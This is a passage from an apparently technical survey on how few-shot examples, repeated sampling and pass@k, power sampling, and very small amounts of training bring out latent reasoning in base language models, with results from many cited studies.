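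The account can still be a good approximation. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave three chat models up to 128 examples of yes-or-no questions answered in the character of a certain persona. They modelled the results with two hypotheses, that the persona applies or that it doesn't, and with log odds that rise as examples accumulate:

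log odds after the examples = log odds before + log(P(examples | persona) / P(examples | no persona))

As the formula predicts, the models' behavior changed slowly at first, then quickly, then levelled off. In tests that also adjusted the models' internal activations, the formula's predictions for held-out data had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. But later examples counted for less than earlier ones, whereas in the Curie case each informative example multiplies the odds by 9. These models had all been post-trained, so the formula may fit base models differently.

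### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples only help a model recognize a task, wrong answers in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. Their prompts normally contained 16 examples. In one condition, they replaced the correct answer in each example with one drawn at random from the possible answers, so a glowing film review might have the label "negative".

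Accuracy on new questions usually fell by no more than 5 points when the examples had random labels. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did much better than without examples. The loss might have been small because a random label is correct half the time when there are only two to choose from, so Min and colleagues also tried examples whose answers were all wrong. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its improvement on multiple-choice questions but lost nearly 10 points in classification.

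Other parts of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the usual labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Showing the texts without labels, or the labels without texts, was no better overall than showing no examples. The examples helped by showing what the inputs looked like, which answers were allowed and how to lay them out.

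Min and colleagues concluded that their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning means picking up the connection between inputs and answers. They added that the models did learn in a looser sense, which includes adapting to the format and the kind of text. The averages also hid exceptions, such as GPT-J's loss of nearly 14 points with random labels on a set of sentences from financial news. Min and colleagues acknowledged that another team had since found much larger losses in classification when it reversed all the labels.

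### Labels that mean nothing

Random labels give a model no correct rule to learn, so experiments with them can show that recognizing the task is enough for some success, but not whether the model can learn. Pan and colleagues therefore added a condition in which a model couldn't recognize the task from its labels. They deleted the task description and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with numbers, choosing a new assignment at random for every prompt. A model could then do well only by working out from the examples what the numbers stood for.

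They ran 16 classification tests on three families of base models: GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level as the models grew and the examples increased. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many examples they had, but large models improved steadily. On a test of hate speech in tweets, the largest GPT-3 model scored as follows, in percent:

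| Labels in the examples | 8 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 64 | 66 |
| Random | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| Numbers | 55 | 60 | 64 |

With numbers as labels, the smallest GPT-3 model improved only from 51% to 52%. Model size matters for interpreting the 2022 result, because Min and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and random labels reduce accuracy more in larger models.

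The large models still learned rather little from the examples. Once a model has identified that the examples separate hateful tweets from other ones, it can assign 0 and 1 in only two ways, so learning the assignment takes one bit. Thirty-two tweets can hardly teach a model what hate speech is, so the ability to tell the tweets apart must have come mostly from pretraining, with the prompt adding a code for reporting the result. Pan and colleagues also noted that models might map the pattern back to concepts they already had, which would make this learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'".

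### Looking inside the model

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two processes in attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They scored each head on how strongly its output pointed toward the set of possible labels, and separately on how much it favored the correct label over the others. The top-scoring heads on the two measures were largely different, and disabling each group had separable effects on recognition and learning.

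Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, mostly turned out to serve recognition. Other researchers had considered them the most important heads for few-shot prompting. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20% for recognition, but only around the top 50% for learning. But a head that favors the correct label may be using knowledge the model already had, so a high "learning" score on an ordinary sentiment test is weak evidence that the model has learned a new rule.

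Recognition and learning may even interfere with each other. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked both abilities through pretraining in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* and found that the two abilities competed. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at using examples.

*ELICIT* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2024) replaced the examples in the prompt with a vector derived from them. The researchers ran a model on a prompt with 16 examples and saved its internal state at the last token, a list of numbers called a task vector. They later added a suitable vector to the model's state as it processed a new question without examples. Across 20 tasks and four models, this improved on prompting without examples by an average of 11.4%. With a library of vectors from mathematics tasks only, a Mistral model's mathematics score rose from 2.6% to 21.3%. A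 single vector can't hold 16 worked problems in any detail, so it probably works mainly by indicating the task, as expected if examples work through recognition. However, the researchers used labelled data to decide where in the network to add each vector.

In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show mathematically that reading a context has the same effect on a network's output as a small, temporary change to some of its weights, which makes prompting look like a brief form of training. But this result holds for any context, including an uninformative cue, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular prompt taught the model anything.

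### Rules the model can't already know

A better test of learning uses rules that contradict what the model knows, such as reversed labels, where "negative" means positive in every example. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models can't make this switch. On two sets of film reviews, their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The paper emphasizes a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but it defines that rate as the share of answers that match both the true label and its reverse. With two labels, no answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

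*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found the opposite in models of similar size. It reports that when labels such as "hate" and "non-hate" were swapped, every model tested gained from the examples, and models built on attention gained most as examples were added. The different tasks and models may explain the disagreement, but small size doesn't rule out learning a reversed rule.

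Reversing labels still leaves the model with a familiar distinction. *MatheMagic* (2025) goes further by changing the rules of arithmetic, so that a model's usual answer is wrong. Without examples or an explanation, models scored about 20%, and none scored above 0.4% once questions they could get right without knowing the new rule were removed. With 512 examples, Qwen2.5 72B reached 44.1%. Recognizing a familiar task can't explain that increase, because ordinary arithmetic gives the wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 also improved steadily until about 32 examples, then levelled off.

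But when the prompt stated the rule and gave no examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7%. So the model could usually carry out the altered arithmetic, and its main difficulty was working out the rule. A prompter who states the rule does that work for the model. A prompter who gives 512 examples often supplies enough information to work out the rule, but leaves the model to do it. The model's contribution can therefore differ considerably between two correct answers to the same question.

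Models can read far longer prompts than they could in 2021, but adding examples doesn't reliably make them more competent. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt worked as well as additional training on 5,000, but that performance fell sharply beyond about 900 examples. *AdapShot* (2026) tried up to 1,024 and found that the best number differed by model and task. Even with all 1,024, Llama-3.2-3B answered only 23% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. That makes sense if the model lacks the facts, since solved trivia questions seldom contain the answer to a new one.

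### Three examples and an assistant

Examples can also bring out a general way of responding. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much post-training had changed Llama 2. They had the chat version answer 1,000 requests and compared each token with the base version's predictions at the same point. On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were the base model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were among its top three. The differences were mostly in refusals and in words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". But at each point the base model was given the text the chat model had already written, which is itself a very informative prompt.

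They then tried to get the same behavior without any training. Their prompt, called URIAL, consisted of a description of a helpful and honest assistant and three questions with model answers, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. These are the average grades:

| Model | Base, no examples | Base, with URIAL | Post-trained |
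|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

The three examples included one about renewable energy and one about interrogating a suspect without violating their rights. They can't have taught Llama 2 the facts it needed for 1,000 varied requests, so the model must already have known them. When Lin and colleagues gave Mistral a different set of three examples, the average score hardly changed, from 4.63 to 4.64.

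The prompter still supplied a good deal. Lin and colleagues carefully wrote each example answer to restate the question in a friendly way, give a detailed list where appropriate and end with a summary. With ordinary question-and-answer examples and no description of an assistant, Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18. Much of the difference came from this style, which people had chosen because they knew what readers and graders like.

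*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) repeated the comparison on more models and found that URIAL did significantly worse than post-training on the second turn of a conversation, probably because its examples showed only single exchanges. It also found that base models could follow instructions without URIAL if the sampling settings were right, so a comparison that uses poor settings may overstate how much the examples add. The examples probably add even less now, because many base models are trained partly on instruction data.

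Lin and colleagues expected that models would still need post-training for coding, mathematics and acting as agents, and didn't claim that examples could replace all of it.

### The examples nobody counted

A prompt that contains five examples may have been chosen using hundreds more. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) pointed out that researchers often tried many prompts on a large set of questions with known answers, kept the best and reported its score as "few-shot". Perez and colleagues called this tuned few-shot learning. In true few-shot learning, the prompter has only the few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt.

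Perez and colleagues measured the difference on 41 kinds of fact, such as a person's place of birth, with about 12 candidate wordings for each. They gave five examples to each of nine models, the largest of which was the full-size GPT-3. To choose a wording from these examples alone, they used cross-validation. They hid one example, gave the model the other four, checked how well it predicted the hidden answer, and repeated this for each of the five. They also tried a similar method in which the model predicted each example from those before it.

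Wordings chosen in these ways scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average wording and the best. For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random guess. In about 27% of cases, the chosen wording was worse than an average one by around 13%. More examples didn't clearly help, even with up to 40 on the smaller models. The researchers seem to have identified the best wording from the same questions they scored it on, which would exaggerate the gap a little.

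The objection applies equally to prompts without examples. Perez and colleagues note that the developers of CLIP, OpenAI's image classifier, reported "zero-shot" accuracy on a standard test after using the test's 1.28 million training images to tune their prompts and label names. Perez and colleagues recommend counting every labelled example that influenced any decision, even if it isn't in the prompt. The search that found "Okay" partly avoids the problem because it used no correct answers.

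Choosing one of 12 wordings takes at most 3.6 bits of information, but choosing well may require hundreds of labelled answers. The prompter's share includes those answers and the judgement of whoever wrote the candidate wordings. Neither gives the model new knowledge of where people were born, so a model that gives the right birthplace under the best wording already had that fact in its weights.

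Other few-shot successes also combine what the prompter supplied with what the model could already do. In the translation test, the prompter supplied the French sentence, the direction of translation and a layout, and the model supplied the English. With numbered labels, the prompter also supplied a code for categories that the model could already mostly tell apart. The altered arithmetic differs because the prompt supplied the rule, so a correct answer depended on new information as well as on the model's ability to infer or apply the rule.

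## What choosing among many outputs supplies

A prompter can also get higher scores without changing the prompt. In repeated sampling, the model answers the same question many times, and a person or program keeps one of the answers. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that a coding model resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, when it had one try at each issue, and 56% when it had 250.

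A correct answer among 250 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* therefore separates coverage (whether the model generates a correct solution at all) from precision (whether anyone can identify it). The best-known argument that base models have latent reasoning ability rests on coverage alone.

### Counting a problem as solved

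The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing exactly k answers and looking would give a noisy estimate. Researchers instead draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers are correct and k is 3, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them use only the eight wrong ones. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53, while pass@1 is 0.2. The score on a test is the average pass@k over its problems.

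When k equals n, the formula can only give 0 or 1. A model that solves a problem once in 1,024 tries has a pass@1,024 of 1 for that problem, the same as a model that solves it every time.

Developers now use pass@k to judge base models before post-training. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that base models often make formatting errors and vary a lot between samples. Two of the models it compares could solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt, but rarely did. Two others, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did much worse without examples, so pass@k may underestimate a model that needs a better prompt, even with many tries.

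### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare base models with reward-trained versions of the same models on six mathematics tests, to find out what the training adds. The base models were Qwen2.5 in three sizes from 7 to 32 billion weights, the mathematical version of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. The largest k was 128 for most of the larger tests and 1,024 for the competitions AMC 23 and AIME 2024. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, without examples.

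With one try, the reward-trained models were ahead. As the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its reward-trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems and its reward-trained version solved 19, all of which were among the 23.

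In some of the results, the base model given many tries only matched the trained models and did not overtake them. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different reward methods and tested it on a set of olympiad-level problems. One-try accuracy rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%. With 256 tries, the base model scored 69.1%, and the trained versions scored between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH-500, all six trained versions were slightly ahead of the base model even at 256 tries. Longer training seemed to reduce coverage. When one of the methods ran for 450 steps instead of 150, one-try accuracy on the olympiad-level problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, but the score with 256 tries fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

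Many researchers took these results as proof of latent reasoning. Sampling again doesn't change the prompt or the weights, so a correct solution on the 700th try comes from the same model as the failure on the first. If reward training had taught new ways to reason, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in any number of tries. Yue and colleagues found hardly any such problems. They concluded that the reasoning was already in the base model and that training made it come up more often. As further evidence, they found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, although they checked only two problems.

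### How far guessing gets

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *A Theory of LLM Information Susceptibility* (2026) notes. Someone who knows no mathematics and picks a number at random has a chance of 1 in 1,000 on each try. The chance of at least one hit in k tries is:

1 − (999/1,000)^k

Blind guessing has about a 23% chance of solving a problem in 256 tries and a 64% chance in 1,024. A program that printed every number from 0 to 999 would solve all the problems on the test. On a 30-problem contest, blind guessing with 1,024 tries would solve about 19 problems on average, as many as the reward-trained model did. Yue and colleagues don't state how many tries they allowed for that count, but their curves for AIME 2024 run to 1,024.

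Guesses can also favor common answers. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues ignored each question and listed answers in order of how common they were in the training problems. On mathematical and factual questions, this did better than repeated sampling from some models. In *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model given 8,192 tries per problem scored 100% on a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers.

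To see how much luck could matter in practice, we can compare blind guessing with a more recent experiment. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sampled 512 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from the base model Qwen3-4B and from a reward-trained version. These are the percentages of problems solved:

| Tries | Blind guessing | Base model | Reward-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
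| 1 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 31.0 | 39.4 |
| 64 | 6.2 | 43.3 | 51.9 |
| 256 | 22.6 | 61.6 | 61.4 |

The base model scores far above blind guessing in every row, so luck can't account for most of its score. But luck could account for much of the late rise. The base model gained 31 points between 16 and 256 tries, and random guessing on the 69% of problems it hadn't yet solved would have added about 15.

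Luck probably also helps the base model more than the trained one, because its answers vary more and so are more likely to include the right one by accident. In another run with 16 responses per problem, the base model gave an average of 9.4 different final answers and the trained model gave 8.0. These figures are only rough, since a model's wrong answers are not uniform guesses, but a lead of 0.2 points at 256 tries is no reason to think that the base model can solve more problems by reasoning.

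### Looking at the working

Yue and colleagues tried to control for guessing. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the AIME 2024 questions directly, without working, and removed the 12 that it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. They found the same pattern in coding tests, where a lucky guess is very unlikely because a program has to pass a whole set of checks. But those experiments started from models that had already been through some post-training, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

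The paper's best evidence came from reading the solutions by hand. On seven of the 18 AIME problems, the base model reached the correct answer at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one solution with valid working. The reward-trained model had six such low-accuracy problems, and it solved four of them with valid working. This is good evidence that the base model sometimes reasons correctly on problems it nearly always fails, but a difference of five against four is very weak evidence that its reasoning covers more problems than the reward-trained model's.

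Even someone who reads the working has to judge whether it is good enough. As examples of the base model's ability, Yue and colleagues printed two solutions with correct answers, picked by hand from 2,048 outputs. One is for a problem about how many of the 900 residents of Aimeville own all four of certain items. The model first got a negative number of residents, rejected it as impossible and eventually reached the correct answer, 73. The final equation has the right form, but the model had added four numbers and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracted 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, but a strict marker would still not accept the working. The cancellation may have been a coincidence, or the model may have memorised the answer from its training data.

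*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the reasoning systematically. It counted a try as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, then applied the usual pass@k formula. An 8-billion-weight reasoning model judged each solution's reasoning several times. The paper compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a strong reward-trained version.

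With ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up with the trained model. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to k = 1,024. AIME 2025 is the more informative test because it took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 23, and there was none on Minerva.

The main weakness is that the judge is a model trained to write long, careful solutions, so it might rate solutions in that style more highly. Wen and colleagues did check some of its verdicts by hand, and they got similar results with stricter and looser voting rules. Their results still show that pass@k can make a base model look better than it is when the working isn't checked.

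Whether a base model catches up also depends on the model and the task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the base and reward-trained models' curves on AIME crossed at 7 billion weights but never at 32 billion, even when the reasoning wasn't checked. On a set of logic puzzles, reward training increased coverage at both sizes.

### Requiring some reliability

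Dragoi and colleagues propose a different remedy. They count a problem as solved only if at least a given share, τ, of the model's answers are correct. Suppose one model gets every problem right half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With two tries, the first model's score rises to 75% and the second's stays at 50%, so pass@k favours the first. With τ at 80%, the first model is credited with no problems, while the second is still credited with half.

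They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of this new measure over all values of τ, with weights of k(1 − τ)^(k−1). For large k, almost all of the weight falls on tiny success rates. At k = 1,024, half of it falls on rates below 0.07%, less than the 0.1% a blind guesser would achieve on AIME.

In tests on five kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 14.9% of problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After a standard form of reward training, these figures rose to 22.7% and 12.0%. The starting model had already learned to follow instructions, so a true base model might have done worse.

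Requiring a minimum success rate can hide real competence. A model that wrote a valid ten-page proof in 1% of its attempts would fail any meaningful threshold, even though nobody writes one that long by accident.

### A program that prints everything

With enough attempts, repeated sampling can produce correct answers without a model. A program that prints every possible string of characters, starting with the shortest, would eventually print a correct solution to every AIME problem and a proof of every provable theorem, so it would have a perfect pass@k for large enough k. But the program contains no information about mathematics. To find a proof in its output, someone would have to recognise it among a vast number of near misses and nonsense, which is no easier than writing it.

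Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually produce correct reasoning, but reply that their base models produced it within 128 or 1,024 tries. This is a good reply for long solutions, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the chance of randomly producing one particular 100-token solution is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁰. There are many ways to write a correct solution, but far too few to make random success likely in that many tries. If a model writes a valid solution once in 1,000 tries, it accounts for almost all of the improvement over random tokens, and whoever picks out that solution supplies the remaining factor of 1,000 (at most 10 bits).

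Random guessing would get a bare three-digit answer right once in 1,000 tries on average. The same success rate, with the same selection, can therefore mean that the model contributed nearly everything or nothing. Its contribution depends on how much more often it succeeds than random guessing would.

### What the selector has to know

Selectors differ in how much they need to know about the problem, and this can greatly affect how often they choose the right answer. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of the 120 AIME problems 16 times, and on average 10% of its answers were correct. The most common answer was correct on 17% of problems. A selector with the answer key would have been right on 30%, because on 16 of the 120 problems the correct answer was among the model's 16 but was not the one chosen by the vote.

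Pass@k assumes that whoever chooses among the outputs has the answer key. That is reasonable for research into what a model can produce, but someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model to provide it. If only the final number matters, they could pick it out just as well from the output of a program that prints every integer from 0 to 999.

A majority vote requires no knowledge of mathematics, only a way to tell whether two answers are the same. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another, because the correct answer can then win with 5 votes out of 16. The search that found the opening "Okay" also relied on correct answers tending to agree. But a vote fails when one wrong answer is more common than the correct one. On the 2023 problems, voting scored 10.0%, slightly worse than the 10.6% for a single answer. *Large Language Monkeys* found that both voting and choosing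 with a model trained to score answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

A proof checker can do much better without having the solution in advance. It is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, so it accepts a valid proof that nobody has seen before. The model still has to write the proof, and a person usually has to state the theorem in a form the checker can read. Repeated sampling is most useful with selectors like this, which can pick out a correct answer when the samples contain one.

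Software tests are a weaker check because a faulty program can pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* points out that extra samples can't fix this. A weak model therefore can't become a strong one just by trying again until the tests pass. Suppose a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and 5% of faulty ones. Out of 10,000 programs, 500 correct and 475 faulty ones will pass, so a program that passes is correct only about 51% of the time, no matter how many programs the model writes. If the model were right half the time, about 95% of the programs that passed would be correct.

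A person with taste can tell which of ten story openings is best without an answer key, and perhaps without being able to state a rule. This selection is hard to measure. The model wrote every word of the chosen opening, and random typing would never have produced it. But the choice can make the model seem much better than its typical output, especially if readers never see the other nine. Yue and colleagues' selection of two solutions from 2,048 is a mild example, and they told readers about it.

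The model can also select among its own outputs. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produce many answers and then check them itself. They designed the procedure, but the model judged each answer, and its performance kept improving as they scaled this up.

### Letting probability choose

In October 2025, Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, went further and used only the probabilities that a base model assigns to its own text. Their method, power sampling, needs no answer key, checker or further training. If p(x) is the probability that the model writes the response x, they try to sample each response with this probability instead:

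p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α

The sum is over all possible responses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. With α = 1, nothing changes. With α = 4, which they used, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. As α grows without limit, only the most probable response remains.

An older method, low-temperature sampling, applies the same power to each token separately, which can give quite different results. Suppose a model begins with "So" 40% of the time and then always writes the same response. The other 60% of the time it begins with "Let", followed by one of three equally likely responses, each with a total probability of 20%. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴ and chooses "So" only 16% of the time. Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ with 3 × 0.2⁴ and chooses "So" 84% of the time, because "So" leads to the most probable complete response.

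Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that only needs to compare two candidates at a time. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version, using this probability:

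min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q is the chance of proposing one version when starting from the other. Including it corrects for the model's tendency to propose some rewrites more often than others. After ten attempts the program moves on to the next block, though later rewrites can still change earlier blocks. For a typical answer, the process generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

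Karan and Du compared this with reward training on mathematics. These are the one-answer scores, in percent, for their two base models:

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (short programs) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| with power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| after reward training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
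| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| with low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| with power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| after reward training | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Power sampling came close to reward training in mathematics and beat it in programming, which the reward training hadn't covered. In tests with the mathematical model on MATH-500, it also kept more variety in the outputs than reward training did, so pass@k continued to rise as k increased. But lowering the temperature alone produced more than half of the improvement in mathematics, with no extra computation. Ordinary sampling at full randomness therefore considerably understates these models' mathematical ability.

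In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that power sampling and two later samplers mostly keep the most probable text they come across, so it's doubtful that power sampling works by reaching its target distribution. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1% with low-temperature sampling and 70.6% with *Power-SMC* (2026), a version of power sampling that is 7 to 40 times faster. Drawing 16 low-temperature answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token gave 67.2%. Keeping the most probable partial answers every 64 tokens gave 70.0%.

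Talwar and colleagues also tried to train the base model to match the target distribution more exactly. The model began to write responses that were far too short, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. So the most probable response is not always a good one, and the samplers may have worked partly because they didn't match the target distribution exactly.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which describes another fast version, takes such results as strong support for the view that the reasoning people credit to reward training is mostly latent in the base model. On these tests, the results are better evidence for that view than a high pass@k. The selection rule contains no mathematical knowledge and has no access to the answers, so a selector's knowledge can't explain the improvement. People did choose α = 4 because it scored best on MATH-500, but accuracy was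 fairly stable for any value from 2 up.

However, the evidence is narrower than the claim. High probability can reflect memorization as well as reasoning, and Wen and colleagues suspect that some MATH-500 problems were in Qwen2.5's training data. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent gain from power sampling on the harder AIME problems.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that power sampling can make correct responses more probable overall but still worsen results when a later step combines several samples, for example by voting. This happens because voting works best with varied attempts, and power sampling concentrates on a few dominant lines of reasoning. They got better results than ordinary voting by adjusting the amount of sharpening to each problem without suppressing moderately probable responses.

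## What small amounts of training bring out or add

The methods described so far leave a model's weights unchanged. Training changes them, so a model that does better afterward may have learned something new. One way to test this is to train the model so little that it could hardly learn anything.

### One problem about wind

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, cut the training set to a single mathematics problem. (This is not the team that tested "Okay" and "chicken", though both have a Wang as first author.) They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model with 1.5 billion weights and extra pretraining on mathematics. At each step the model wrote 1,024 responses to the same problem, and training raised the probability of those that ended in the stored answer. These were the results, in percent:

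| Problems used in training | MATH-500 | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

One of the two problems in the pair asks for the speed of the wind on a sail, given that the pressure varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70, but the stored answer was slightly wrong, at 12.8. Before any training, the model usually got all the earlier steps right, and 57.8% of its trial answers were 12.7 or 12.70. Only 6.3% were 12.8, which gives the stored answer a surprisal of about 4 bits. Training on single problems raised the model's scores in every area that MATH-500 covers, but about 4 bits of slightly wrong information about a cube root can't have taught it algebra, geometry and number theory.

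The model's progress on the tests also had little to do with its progress on the training problem. It was already solving the sail problem nearly every time before step 100, but its average test score rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Toward the end, its responses to the sail problem became long stretches of gibberish in several languages, with the correct working mixed in, but its responses to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

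Much of the improvement probably came from better formatting. Wang and colleagues say that training on some of the single problems may mainly have improved formatting, and that better formatting also explains a large part of the improvement from training on all 1,209. In one experiment, they removed the reward and kept only a standard term that encourages varied output and contains no information about which answers are correct. The MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points, nearly three-quarters of the improvement from the best single problem. Some problems, including the one about the sail, did help beyond formatting.

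The team used many more problems to choose the single one, as researchers do when they tune a few-shot prompt on hundreds of examples they don't count. To find promising problems, they first trained the model on all 1,209 and ranked them by how much its accuracy on each one fluctuated. But the choice didn't matter very much. Nearly every problem they tried raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more, including some near the bottom of the ranking. The exceptions were problems that the model hardly ever solved, so training had almost no successes to reinforce.

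### How few weights have to change

Training on one problem can still adjust all 1.5 billion weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) instead limits the number of weights trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained weights increased, across tasks, model families and model sizes.

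If each weight takes 16 bits, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is enough for about 35 words of plain English. Instructions for a complex task probably wouldn't fit in so little space unless the reader already knew most of what to do. However, "up to half" describes the most favorable cases, and finding the right values for even 100 weights may take a lot of data.

If a small change to the weights works by bringing out something the model already has, it should fail in models that don't have it. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports this pattern in three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, fine-tuned on as few as 29 examples of worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion got better at predicting reasoning text they hadn't trained on, but their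 problem-solving improved little or got worse. All three had already been through post-training, so this is only indirect evidence about base models.

### Counting the bits that training absorbs

The number of examples or weights is a crude measure of how much a model has learned, because one example can contain far more information than another. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring learning in bits and explains the idea with a story about two people, Alice and Bob.

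Alice has a list of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. They have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Alice wants to send Bob the answers in as few bits as possible. She uses a code based on the model's probabilities, in which the number of bits needed to send an answer is its surprisal. Bob decodes the first answer, and both train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. Then Alice sends the next answer, which may take fewer bits because the model has learned from the previous one. At the end Bob has all the answers and the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any weights.

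The total cost is ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓᵢ is the surprisal of answer i just before the model trains on it. Some of these bits don't help with new questions, so they shouldn't count as something learned. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues measure L, the trained model's average surprisal on answers to new questions of the same kind, and subtract it once for each example:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

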